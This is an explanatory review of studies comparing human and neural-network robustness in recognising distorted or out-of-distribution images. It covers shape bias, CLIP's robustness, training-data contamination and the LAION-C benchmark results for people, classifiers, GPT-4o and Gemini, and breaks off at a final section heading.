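# Comparing human and machine robustness to out-of-distribution images

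## What is compared, and what makes the comparison fair

Researchers compare how well people and neural networks can name the object in a photograph when noise, blur, missing fragments or an odd viewpoint makes it harder to recognize. They give both the same pictures and score their answers the same way. Engineers run these experiments because they want vision systems that keep working in snow or bad light, while psychologists and neuroscientists want to find out whether a network can serve as a model of human sight. The best networks overtook people on clear photographs years ago, so the informative differences are now mostly on difficult ones.

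### Image classifiers

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers (commonly 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values each) and passes it through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce a score for every label on a fixed list. The numbers that a picture produces in the middle layers are its representation. A last step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the label with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. The arithmetic uses millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds in labelled pictures and adjusts the weights to raise the score of the correct label. After training, the weights stay fixed. The standard training set, ImageNet, has about 1.3 million photographs under 1,000 labels, more than a hundred of them dog breeds.

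A convolutional network (CNN) runs small filters across the picture, each of which responds to a pattern in a few neighbouring pixels. It stacks these filters in layers, so that later layers cover larger areas. ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers, is the usual reference model. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is distinguished by its training on 400 million web images with their captions. One network processes the images and another the text, and training makes the representations of matching pairs more similar. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. A vision-language model (VLM), in the narrow sense, joins an image network to a language model and answers questions about a picture in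 words. Training on hundreds of millions to billions of web images is called web-scale training.

CNNs, ViTs and CLIP process an image in a single pass from input to output (feedforward processing). The brain also has many connections that loop back and refine the result over time (recurrent processing), and much of the experimental design follows from this difference.

### What "out of distribution" means for a model and for a person

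*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) describes out-of-distribution (OOD) data as test cases that still have a true category but differ from the training data in some of their image statistics. For example, a heavily grained photograph of a bicycle is OOD for a network trained on clean photographs, but its correct category is still "bicycle". Most experiments produce such images by distortion, a controlled change such as noise, blur or lower contrast, usually applied at several strengths.

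Whether an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the model's training set, so the same image can be OOD for one model and ordinary for another. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the line is blurry for networks with huge proprietary training sets. CLIP's training set probably included many greyscale and low-contrast images but few "eidolons", which are images that a program has scrambled until their contours break up.

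"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) is harder to define for people than for machines. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) argue that a person has no finite, controlled training set from which an image could deviate, only a lifetime of varied visual experience that nobody has catalogued. Their objection applies even to cases that look like OOD generalization. For example, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) observe in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that someone who has never been showered with confetti can still recognize objects at a carnival parade, and that their observers had not previously seen many of the exact image manipulations used in the laboratory.

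Their proposal is to define the degree of OOD by how far a distortion lowers human accuracy. For each condition (one distortion at one strength) they compute

Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u

where l_d and l_u are mean human accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, after a logit transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and s_u is the standard deviation on the undistorted ones. The scores fall into four groups: reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD, the last of which holds the conditions where people perform at chance. This puts blur and contrast on one scale, which their raw settings do not allow. It measures difficulty, though, and not novelty. A photograph in inverted colours may be new to an observer and easy; a bicycle in thick fog is familiar and hard. In 7 of 65 distortion conditions, human accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy on undistorted pictures,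 however strange those pictures looked. So the human scale is useful for matching difficulty across distortions, while the term OOD itself keeps its meaning only with respect to a model's training images.

### One trial

The standard procedure comes from the 2018 experiments of Geirhos and colleagues. The observer sits in a dark chamber, chin on a rest, 123 cm from the monitor. A small square appears for 300 ms to fix the observer's gaze. A picture about 6 cm across follows for 200 ms, then a patch of noise, called a backward mask, for another 200 ms. A 4 × 4 grid of icons then appears for 1,500 ms, and the observer clicks on one, guessing if necessary. The sixteen categories are five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear, elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat, airplane) and six household objects (chair, oven, knife, bottle, clock, keyboard). Random guessing would be right 6.25% of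 the time. A missed click, which happened in about 2% of trials, counts as an error. Each trial lasts 2.2 seconds, and most of the experiments had 1,280 trials per person.

The short exposure and the mask bring the human task closer to a network's single pass. People can name an object in the centre of view from a single glance, within about 200 ms. Vision scientists call this ability core object recognition and often attribute it to mainly feedforward processing. The mask cuts short any recurrent processing that would otherwise continue after the picture disappears.

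An ImageNet network has 1,000 possible answers, but the comparison uses only 16 everyday categories. The experimenters therefore match labels to categories using WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog. They assign 227 of the labels to the 16 categories and ignore the rest. To score each category, Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities of its labels in 2018 but averaged them in 2021, which can change the answer. Suppose that 100 dog labels have a total probability of 0.30 and two elephant labels have a total of 0.10. Dog has the higher sum, 0.30 to 0.10, but elephant has the higher average, 0.05 to 0.003.

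ImageNet has roughly the same number of photographs for each fine label, so a category with 100 labels is fifty times as common in a network's training as a category with two. In the experiment, all sixteen categories are equally common. Averaging the probabilities of a category's labels, instead of summing them, corrects for the higher prior probability that training gives to categories with more labels. Retraining the network's last layer on sixteen outputs would be an alternative, but it would require new choices of data and settings that could themselves bias the result.

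The human experiments use few observers and many trials. The 2018 experiments had three to six participants each, all students, one of whom was also an author. Geirhos and colleagues defend this "small-N" approach against crowdsourcing, where many people do a few trials each at home. In a laboratory, researchers can control exposure to the millisecond, calibrate the monitor (which is important for low-contrast pictures), fix the viewing distance, test everyone's eyesight and keep distractions out. In their 2021 experiments, with 90 observers and 85,120 trials, they also showed the same images to several people, which let them check whether people and models fail on the same images (error consistency, κ). The drawback is a narrow sample. Four or five students are enough to measure how blur affects a typical young adult, but they provide only weak evidence about how much people differ.

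### The cat with elephant skin

Much of the debate about how networks recognize objects goes back to images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a style transfer algorithm to keep the contours of a cat photograph but replace its surface patterns with those from a close-up of elephant hide. People call the result a cat. A ResNet-50 assigned "tabby cat" a probability of 71.1% for the original photograph, but assigned "Indian elephant" 63.9% for the altered one.

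The team made 1,280 such cue-conflict images and told observers that there was no right or wrong answer. (The pictures stayed on for 300 ms here, not 200.) If n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

People scored 95.9%, ResNet-50 22.1%, and the three other CNNs between 17% and 43%.

This formula excludes answers that match neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers therefore gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When ImageNet CNNs could choose from all 1,000 labels, they named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. Many of the hybrids are hard for people to recognize too. For example, when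 a keyboard is covered with elephant skin, the keyboard is very hard to see.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds two objections. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture more area. The answer icons were also silhouettes, which may have biased people towards shape. The paper's test used written category names and no hybrids. The experimenters weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% after the experimenters cut the picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% under the same shuffling.

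That is a real challenge to the texture account, but the two manipulations were not equally strong. The team's own measurements show that smoothing at nearly the same setting left about half of the texture signal, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape signal. The two findings could also both hold. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that cue conflict measures which cue dominates when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on either, so a shape-bias score is best read in that limited sense.

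### Performance and competence

The silhouette icons are an example of a general problem. When a person and a network give different answers, the cause may be a difference in what each can recognize, or something as mundane as the response buttons. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, separates the two using a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies, for example, know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air, but they still drop their toys because they lack motor control.

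Firestone proposes three remedies: limit machines as people are limited, limit people as machines are limited, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Zhou and Firestone's study of noise patterns is an example of the second. The patterns look meaningless to people, but networks confidently label them "crossword puzzle". The networks could not answer "grey bars on a swirl", and when people also had to choose from labels the networks could use, they agreed with the networks more often than chance. The cat with elephant skin also fits this scheme. A ResNet-50 trained only on pictures stripped of their original textures reached a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture could use shape, but ordinary ImageNet training had not required it.

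Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, turn similar worries into a checklist:

- Isolate the property in question, since people and networks differ in many ways at once.
- Align the experimental conditions.
- Keep apart a mechanism that is sufficient for a task and one that is necessary.
- Test whether the finding holds beyond the original task.
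- Resist the habit of taking human vision as the reference point.

Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs down to the smallest pieces that people could still recognize. With slightly smaller pieces, human recognition dropped by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while that of machine vision algorithms dropped by only 0.14. The difference seemed fundamental, but the pieces had been found through a search with human observers. When Funke and colleagues used the same search to find a network's own smallest recognizable pieces, its recognition dropped by 0.99. The sudden drop was therefore not unique to people, although the test involved only one network, and people and machines still needed different pieces.

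Even careful reasoning about fairness can go wrong. J. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) found that CNNs performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone presented this as a difference from people deep enough to remain after every correction. Funke and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50, a much deeper network, on 28,000 examples, and it reached high accuracy. With 1,000 examples it did worse on same-different problems than on spatial ones, but people come to the task with years of visual experience, so that result does not establish a deep difference either.

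The sixteen-category experiment has weak points of its own, and they do not all favour the same side.

The 200 ms viewing limit puts people at a disadvantage, since networks have no equivalent limit. Geirhos and colleagues accept that human accuracy might be higher with longer viewing, so "human level" in these experiments means human accuracy after a brief view.

**Answer format.** A forced-choice task does not distinguish a confident answer from a guess. Burgert and colleagues gave their observers a "not clear" button and counted a network's answer as correct only if the network assigned it a probability above 0.5.

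In the first half of the 2018 experiments, people saw pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, while the networks saw only the central 224 × 224. The team later corrected this. File format also mattered, as people in the contrast experiment did 2.68 percentage points better when the pictures had not gone through JPEG compression.

Observers in the 2021 experiments first did 320 practice trials on undistorted pictures, with a beep for every mistake. During the experiment itself, they got no feedback on individual answers. They therefore learned the task without being trained on the distortions. A person may still adapt during an hour of noisy pictures, but a network with fixed weights cannot.

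Sixteen everyday categories are fairer to people than ImageNet's 1,000 fine ones, because few people can tell a hundred breeds of dog apart. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) note in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* that people name things most quickly and naturally at the level of "dog". Networks benefit too, because confusing two terriers no longer counts as an error. The networks had a further advantage in the 2018 experiments, where the test pictures came from ImageNet's training set. They had probably processed the clean originals during training, whereas the human observers had most likely never seen them.

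Human bias, the last item on the checklist, also affects the standard against which researchers measure machines. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Buckner, 2019) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what people can do. The remedy is to test people on the same images instead of assuming they would classify them correctly, because people get most of the images wrong at the strongest distortions. Geirhos and colleagues excluded every condition with average human accuracy below 20% from their 2021 benchmark, because comparing a network's errors with those of people who are guessing is not very informative.

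## Accuracy of people and networks on the same distorted images

By 2017, networks had caught up with people on clear photographs. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) tested whether this also held for blurred and noisy ones. Fifteen observers recruited online sorted photographs of dogs into ten breeds, with no time limit and with example pictures of each breed on the screen. Every photograph appeared first at the strongest of five levels of blur or noise, so that nobody could recognize it from having seen a clearer version. After a wrong answer, it came back later at a weaker level. A right answer also counted for all the weaker levels. The networks went through the same procedure.

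The observers scored 92.9% on clean pictures, about the same as the networks, but were far more accurate on distorted ones. Dodge and Karam also fine-tuned the networks (trained them further) on a mixture of clean and distorted dog pictures, which helped but left them well below human accuracy. Noise reduced the networks' accuracy more than blur did, while people had more trouble with blur.

These observers had no time limit. In a follow-up, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) tested eight people in a laboratory, cut the viewing time to 100 ms and replaced the dog breeds with eight easy categories, including flamingo and elephant. People still did better than the networks trained only on clean pictures. The fine-tuned networks came close to human accuracy at most distortion levels, and people kept a lead only at the strongest levels.

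Too many things changed between the two studies to tell why the gap shrank. The categories were so easy that colour alone may be enough to identify the animal, as Dodge and Karam point out. A plain cross followed each picture instead of a noise mask, so observers could keep processing the picture after its 100 ms were up. In both studies, the networks were fine-tuned on only 25 photographs per category, which is very few for finding out what a network can learn.

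### Two kinds of noise

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve distortions, with 82,880 human trials in the sixteen-category task. They tested three CNNs (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. People and networks did about equally well on images in greyscale or opposite colours. People were slightly more accurate on low contrast and on two manipulations of the images' frequency content, and far more accurate on uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering (which leaves little but fine edges), rotation and eidolons.

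When the networks failed, their answers also clustered in a few categories. People spread their answers fairly evenly over the sixteen categories even when they were mostly guessing, whereas ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost every picture with strong noise, and "dog" or "bird" to pictures with scrambled frequencies. Drawing the network's answer at random from its probabilities, instead of taking the most probable category, would spread its answers more evenly but lower its accuracy. At one moderate noise level, where people scored 75%, making ResNet-50's answers as evenly spread as people's reduced its accuracy to below 10%.

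Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the networks did worse than people because they had never seen distorted images. They trained new ResNet-50s from scratch on distorted photographs of the sixteen categories, which make up about a fifth of ImageNet. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on. The architecture could therefore handle strong distortion, and the shortfall that Dodge and Karam had found after fine-tuning was not a fixed limit.

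Training a network on one kind of noise did not help it recognize images with another. Uniform noise shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels fully black or fully white. To a person, both look like static on an old television, but networks trained on either one performed close to chance on the other. Training on more kinds of image did not fix this. Networks trained on eight kinds at once, leaving out one of the two noises, did well on all eight but scored 11 to 14% on the missing one. Chance is 6.25%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored above 70%. Since nobody can train on every possible distortion, Geirhos and colleagues concluded that adding distorted images to the training set might not be enough.

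The human side of this comparison is incomplete because nobody measured how well people do on salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues' claim that the two noises are about equally hard is plausible, but it rests on informal comparisons.

The networks' failure was also less general than it first looked. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding random noise to half of the pictures. Its accuracy on blur, weather effects and digital faults such as JPEG compression, none of which it had trained on, rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, with almost no loss on clean photographs. Training on noise can therefore help with other corruptions, although the network still got more than half of those pictures wrong. Rusak and colleagues attributed the earlier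 failure to much more severe noise. It was more severe largely because it was stronger relative to the picture. The strongest uniform noise in the 2018 experiments had a standard deviation of about 0.52 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.5 that worked best for Rusak and colleagues, but Geirhos and colleagues had first reduced their pictures to 30% contrast.

### Fifty-two models on seventeen sets of images

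In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with a new generation of models and 17 sets of images. Twelve reuse the distortions of 2018. The team had to collect the human answers again because each observer in 2018 saw a different selection of pictures, which ruled out comparing errors picture by picture. The other five sets are sketches, outlines from an edge filter, silhouettes, photographs in the style of paintings, and the cue-conflict hybrids such as the cat with elephant skin.

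Geirhos and colleagues chose 52 models, with 24 standard CNNs as the baseline. The other 28 were newer and differed from the baseline in training objective (what the training algorithm rewards), architecture or amount of training data. Eight self-supervised and five adversarially trained networks used the ResNet-50 architecture but had different objectives. Five vision transformers had a different architecture, and two of them were also trained on more data. Nine CNNs, from the BiT-M, SWSL and Noisy Student families, were trained on 14 million to 940 million images. CLIP differed from the baseline in all three respects.

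Here are some of the mean accuracies over the 17 sets, leaving out undistorted pictures and conditions that people could hardly do:

| Model | Architecture | Training images | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CNN | 1.3 million | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 1.3 million | 55.9% |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 1.3 million | 58.4% |
| BiT-M, ResNet-50 type | CNN | 14 million | 65.4% |
| SWSL, ResNet-50 type | CNN | 940 million | 67.7% |
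| CLIP | ViT | 400 million | 70.8% |
| ViT-L | ViT | 14 million | 73.3% |
| Noisy Student | CNN | 300 million | 82.9% |

CLIP came close to the human average, ViT-L passed it, and Noisy Student passed it by a large margin. Two years later, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported even higher accuracy on the same benchmark for a transformer trained on about 4 billion images.

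The best models beat people on twelve of the sets, including uniform noise, which had been one of the hardest distortions for every network in 2018. People remained ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge outlines, cue-conflict hybrids and blur. All five remove surface detail or replace it with false detail, but leave the outline mostly intact, which fits the idea that people rely more on shape. However, models led on pictures in the style of paintings, which also have false textures, so the fit is imperfect. An answer for a hybrid counted as correct only if it named the shape, so the human lead there partly reflects how answers were scored. When Xu and colleagues reanalysed the human data in 2026 with a range of CNNs, transformers and CLIP-type models, the models usually did better on nearly undistorted pictures, but people still often did better when the blur was strong.

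High accuracy is also not the same as humanlike accuracy. To measure the second, Geirhos and colleagues took the difference between a person's accuracy and a model's in each condition, squared it, and averaged over conditions, observers and image sets:

A = mean of (accuracy of person − accuracy of model)²

CLIP had the lowest value, 0.023, or a typical difference of about 15 percentage points. ResNet-50 had a value of 0.087, or about 29 points. Noisy Student was the most accurate model but had a value of 0.040, or about 20 points, because this measure also counts differences where a model does better than people. A substantial gap also remained on the separate question of whether models and people fail on the same pictures.

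### Data, objective and architecture

Geirhos and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the 52 accuracies to separate the three factors. Only data size, coded as ImageNet or more than ImageNet, had a significant effect of its own. Being a transformer had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.86), although architecture did interact with data size. Individual models in the table show the same pattern. Going from 50 layers to 152 adds 2.5 points, while training a ResNet-50 on 940 million images adds 11.8. Most of that gain appears by 14 million images, where the BiT-M version is 9.5 points ahead of the standard one.

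The experiment was not controlled, however, because the team mostly used models that other groups had already trained, each with its own recipe. Only twelve of the 52 had trained on more than ImageNet. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) object in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* that such comparisons often confuse the effect of the objective with those of architecture, scale and data. They held the other factors fixed and varied only the objective, in eleven steps from pure labelling to pure modelling of what images look like. On the distorted images, the network whose errors best matched people's had an objective between the two extremes, so the objective alone can affect at least how humanlike the errors are.

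In the 2021 comparison, most changes to the training objective helped little. Self-supervised networks learn without labels. The ones that Geirhos and colleagues tested are trained to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture. Many researchers hoped that learning without labels would bring networks closer to people, who also learn to recognize things without hundreds of labelled examples. Five of the eight self-supervised models did no better than ordinary CNNs. The other three, all versions of a method called SimCLR, were much better on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass images.

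SimCLR alters its copies by cropping, flipping, blurring and distorting the colours, a practice called data augmentation. Geirhos and colleagues therefore compared the SimCLR models with networks that had trained on the same alterations but with ordinary labels. These networks generalized just as well, so the gain came from the augmentation and not from learning without labels. None of the alterations involved noise or anything like high-pass filtering, so training on some alterations did help with others, unlike in 2018.

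Adversarial training gave even worse results. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. Adversarial training searches for the most damaging change within a size limit and trains the network to resist it. Geirhos and colleagues tested five ResNet-50s with limits from 0 to 5. Stronger adversarial training made the networks more vulnerable to random distortions, and rotating images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by about 50%. Averaged over all 17 sets, accuracy fell less, from 54.5% without adversarial training to 50.1% with the strongest. Rusak and colleagues had found a larger drop on their own set of corruptions, from 39.2% to 29.1%, with fog and low contrast among the worst cases.

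Yet the shape bias of these networks rose steadily with the strength of the adversarial training, and eventually exceeded that of nearly all the other models. A network can therefore become more humanlike on the cue-conflict test while becoming less robust to distortion.

### Why CLIP did well

CLIP differs from a standard ResNet-50 in its data, labels, objective and architecture, and its good results could come from any of them. Geirhos and colleagues tried to separate these factors. They doubted that the amount of data explained the results, because Noisy Student was trained on a similar amount and its errors were much less like people's. That argument concerns how humanlike the errors are, and for accuracy alone, Noisy Student is if anything evidence that a lot of data is enough.

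Better labels might also have explained CLIP's robustness, since about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. To test this, the team had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, then trained one ResNet-50 from scratch on CLIP's top answer for each picture and another on its full set of probabilities. The second network reproduced CLIP's probabilities on clean photographs almost exactly, but neither network was more robust to distorted images than an ordinary ResNet-50.

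The remaining possible explanation was CLIP's training objective, which is to match images with captions. But OpenAI had also trained a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer, and it did fairly poorly on everything except high-pass images. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that neither the objective nor the architecture is sufficient, and that the two interact. The result also counts against data size as the whole explanation, because this network had trained on the same 400 million images.

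A year later Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, reached a clearer answer by training models under matched conditions. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

ρ = (accuracy on the shifted images) − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

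β is the accuracy that ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet score typically reach on shifted images. Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one network on the captions and another on the usual labels. Training on captions made no difference to robustness, and both networks were far less robust than CLIP.

Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the language and keeping varied images. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr photographs without their text, and then on simple labels made by searching the captions for category names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted images, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained with the full captions. The two models had similar effective robustness. Different prompts and other contrastive objectives did not explain CLIP's advantage,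 so they attributed it to the more diverse training images. They argued that captions help indirectly, by making it easy to collect such images without labeling them.

Fang and colleagues ruled out training set size as a cause because earlier studies had shown that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. This need not contradict the 2021 result. The larger training sets in 2021 were also more varied, so the regression could not separate the effects of size and variety. It also predicted accuracy rather than effective robustness, and accuracy does rise with size.

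The role of architecture is less clear. Fang and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that architecture does not affect CLIP's robustness, but it made a large difference in the 2021 tests. The two lines of work used mostly different images. Fang and colleagues tested sketches, artworks, and objects in unusual positions, and only the sketches were also among the 17 sets, so their explanation for CLIP may not extend to noise and blur.

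### Brief viewing and web training

People saw each picture for only 200 ms. More time could only widen their lead on the five sets where they beat the models, but it might shrink or reverse the models' lead on the other twelve.

The other limit is that the training data of web-trained models may include some of the distortions. The 17 sets were designed to differ from ImageNet, as *LAION-C* (2025) notes of the standard robustness benchmarks generally. A high score on greyscale and low-contrast pictures may therefore reflect training on those distortions, as it did for the 2018 networks that were trained and tested on the same distortion.

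Prior exposure to the distortions is unlikely to explain all of the models' advantage. Models also led on eidolons and scrambled frequencies, which hardly anyone posts online, and ViT-L passed the human average after training on 14 million ImageNet pictures, far fewer than a web-scale dataset contains. People kept their lead on sketches, even though sketches are common online. But the 2021 experiments cannot show how much of the web-trained models' advantage came from prior exposure, because nobody outside OpenAI could search CLIP's training images for the distortions.

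## Distortions that web-scale training data does not contain

The non-profit LAION has published LAION-400M, an open substitute for CLIP's unreleased training images, with about 400 million captioned images from the web. A CLIP model trained on it scores 62.9% on ImageNet, close to the 63.4% of OpenAI's model. Because the training set is open, researchers can remove images that resemble the test images and retrain the model to see how much its accuracy depended on them.

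### Removing lookalikes, then whole styles

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic attempt in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They tested six benchmarks and found the largest effect on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's categories. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of these drawings, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP recognized 69% of the drawings that had a duplicate in its training set, but only 35% of those least like anything in it. This gap suggests memorization, although drawings that resemble nothing on the web may be harder to recognize simply because they are unusual.

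To find out, they measured the similarity s between two pictures by comparing the representations that a CLIP model forms of them. They then removed a web picture x from the training set if, for any test drawing t,

s(t, x) > the highest s(t, y) for any picture y in ImageNet

Removing 8.3 million lookalikes of the test drawings from the web collection of 201 million pictures left it no closer to those drawings than ImageNet was. The accuracy of a newly trained CLIP model on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. ImageNet-trained models that do equally well on ordinary photographs typically get about 14%, so the lookalikes accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead.

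However, the rule removed only pictures close to a particular test drawing. It might remove drawings of dogs that resembled a test drawing of a dog, but it left drawings of cats and chairs. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call it domain contamination when a training set contains the style of a test but none of its pictures. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions (sketches, paintings, cartoons and other images with simplified textures) or ambiguous, and used most of these labels to train classifiers that sorted the remaining web images. More than 6% of the thinned-out training set from 2023 were renditions.

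They then trained one CLIP model on 57 million photographs and another on 57 million random web images. The first model scored slightly higher on photographs (39.7% against 37.0%) but less than half as much on renditions (17.8% against 39.6%). Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised its rendition score to 40.8%. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would have made up for it.

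Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". That goes further than their experiment. The photographs-only model lost every other style at once, so it is unclear whether CLIP needs sketches in order to recognize sketches, or only needs practice with a variety of styles. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated the two by training much smaller CLIP models on controlled mixtures of photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. These are the results for sketches:

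| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| All styles, but sketches only of other objects on the answer list | 28.1% |
| All styles, but sketches only of objects not on the answer list | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Going from the first row to the last adds about 25 points, and about 11 of those come without any sketches, so some of the generalization is real. But the other styles included doodles, which are also line drawings, and when doodles were the style left out, no mixture of the others helped much. In the third row, adding some sketches made the model slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suspected that it had learned a shortcut of classifying any sketch as one of the objects it had seen in sketches, which was wrong for every test picture.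 The fourth row supports this, because there the shortcut no longer led to a possible answer.

### Six invented distortions

Researchers can filter sketches out of a training set, but blur and noise are much harder to filter, because they occur all over the web and in every degree. One way around this, which *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) explores for image styles, is to make a finished CLIP model unlearn some of them. Li, Klein and colleagues left the models alone and invented distortions that the web is unlikely to contain. Their benchmark, *LAION-C*, is meant to replace ImageNet-C, a widely used set of 15 corruptions such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG damage. It has six distortions, each at five strengths:

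- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with an unrelated photograph of a similar average colour.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture in short, bent, upright strokes.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the picture sideways and slides the colour channels apart.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid.
- Geometric Shapes scatters 150 to 1,000 circles, squares and stars over the picture, which hides 62% to 93% of the object.
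- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs over the picture, which hides 66% to 92% of the object.

The team applied these distortions to 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 273 for each of sixteen categories, producing 131,040 test images. The categories are again everyday ones, but only about half match those in the 2018 experiments. The new ones include fish, snakes, butterflies and musical instruments.

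The claim that these distortions are rare on the web rests on three kinds of evidence, none of them conclusive. The team searched LAION's images for the ImageNet-C corruptions by name and easily found examples. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C is no longer OOD for web-trained models, but not evidence of how common the new distortions are. Photomosaics and glitch art are popular online, and the code for Glitched was modelled on a public tool for making glitch art.

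The second kind of evidence is that the same models do much worse on LAION-C than on a sixteen-category version of ImageNet-C. But the team chose distortions that models found hard, and a distortion can be hard without being new, for example because it covers nine tenths of the object.

Finally, they measured the distance between whole collections of images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network turns every image into a representation, and the FID compares the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the two sets of representations:

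FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The distance is zero if the means and covariances match. The distance from LAION's images was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This large difference describes the collections on average, so a few thousand similar pictures could still exist among hundreds of millions. The studies of sketches suggest that a small share of training images can matter a lot.

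### People against 58 classifiers, GPT-4o and Gemini

The team tested 58 image classifiers, from older CNNs to very large transformers. They also gave 48,000 of the images to two vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and told them to choose one of the sixteen categories and to guess if unsure.

Nineteen students each did 600 trials, 11,400 in all, in a darkened cabin. Each picture stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had 2 seconds to click on an icon. Practice trials used other distortions so that students could not get used to the test distortions in advance. Students earned a bonus for each block of trials with high accuracy.

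Here are the accuracies in percent, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would give 6.25.

| Distortion | Best classifier | Best person | Average person | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Vertical Lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Glitched | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
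| Geometric Shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 | 36.5 | 38.1 |

On Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, the best classifier and the best person are roughly tied. Each person did only about 300 trials per distortion, which gives a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so the differences in these three rows mean little. People did beat every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. In the other three rows, the best classifier is ahead by 18 to 41 points.

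GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 50.2%, both above the average person's 47.0%, but their lead comes from the last three rows. The average person beat both models on Mosaic and Glitched. When asked to explain its answers, Gemini described a dog's head, front legs and fur in a mild Mosaic image of a fish. GPT-4o's mistakes on Stickers typically came from naming what was on the stickers.

### Why the models win where they do

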